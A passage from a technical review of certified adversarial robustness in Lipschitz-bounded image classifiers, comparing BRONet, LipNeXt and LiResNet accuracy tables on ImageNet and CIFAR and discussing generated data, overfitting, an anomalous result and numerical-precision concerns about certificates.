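| The same, with logit annealing loss | 36.6 → 39.4 | 18.7 → 20.6 |
| BRONet, with logit annealing loss | 37.6 → 40.7 | 19.6 → 21.6 |

All three networks gained about 3 points at 36/255 without getting larger. At 40.7%, BRONet scores higher than the billion-parameter LipNeXt and half a point lower than the 2-billion-parameter one. The 3-point lead over earlier work that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report at this radius holds only if BRONet's result is excluded. LipNeXt is still almost 5 points ahead in clean accuracy.

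Neither limited capacity nor limited data alone therefore explains the difficulty on ImageNet. More images helped an 86-million-parameter network, which suggests it had not exhausted its capacity, and LipNeXt's gains from more parameters suggest that data isn't the only limit. Lai and colleagues used generated data only with small networks, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson used none on ImageNet, so it isn't known whether the gains from more data and larger networks add up.

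On the CIFAR datasets, the limit on network size is clearer when no generated data is used. When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson enlarged LipNeXt further, clean accuracy kept rising but CRA fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, but give no figures for the larger networks. The 256-million-parameter network's lower CRA on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 may be an early sign of it. It could also mean that the larger network classifies more images correctly but fewer with wide margins. CRA on the training images would help distinguish these explanations.

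Adding generated images allowed them to train a larger network.

| Network with generated data | CIFAR-10 clean / CRA at 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 CRA at 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-100 CRA at 72/255 (%) | CIFAR-100 CRA at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with BRO layers, 68M | 87.2 / 78.3 | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| LipNeXt, 256M | 88.2 / 79.2 | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
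| LipNeXt, 512M | 92.7 / 81.7 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

Generated data raised the 256-million-parameter network's CRA at 36/255 by 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on CIFAR-100. Both gains are more than twice those from quadrupling the parameters without generated data.

The 512-million-parameter network's 55.2% is the highest CRA in these comparisons for CIFAR-100, but it is an odd result. Doubling the parameters raised CRA by 4.0 points at 36/255 but by only 0.7 at 72/255, and clean accuracy rose by only 1.5. Between 36/255 and 72/255, CRA falls by 16 points in this network, compared with 11 to 13 in the others that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list with generated data. A larger network could have many images with margins just above 36/255, but a misprint or an unusual training run is also possible. At 108/255, its CRA is only about one point higher than that of a network with an eighth of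 the parameters.

### Independent checks

All the LipNeXt results above come from its designers. Some later work on Lipschitz-bounded networks still uses small images. For example, Chiron and colleagues tested their 2026 training method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Replication is important here because a coding error can increase CRA unnoticed. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet et al., 2025) collected the published layers in one software library and tested each numerically. It found that the original version of the Householder activation, a 2022 alternative to MinMax, lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. In a network with ten such activations, the true constant could be up to 32 times the assumed one, and every certified radius would have to shrink by the same factor.

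The main concern with LipNeXt is numerical precision. Brau and colleagues point out that its reduced-precision training makes the Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which can round a number by up to 0.4%. If rounding made each of 32 blocks stretch distances by that much, the network's Lipschitz constant would be 1.14, and a certificate for a radius of 36/255 would cover only about 32/255. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson don't state which precision they used for certification. Measuring the singular values of the finished weights and certifying with 32-bit numbers would show whether the rounding matters.
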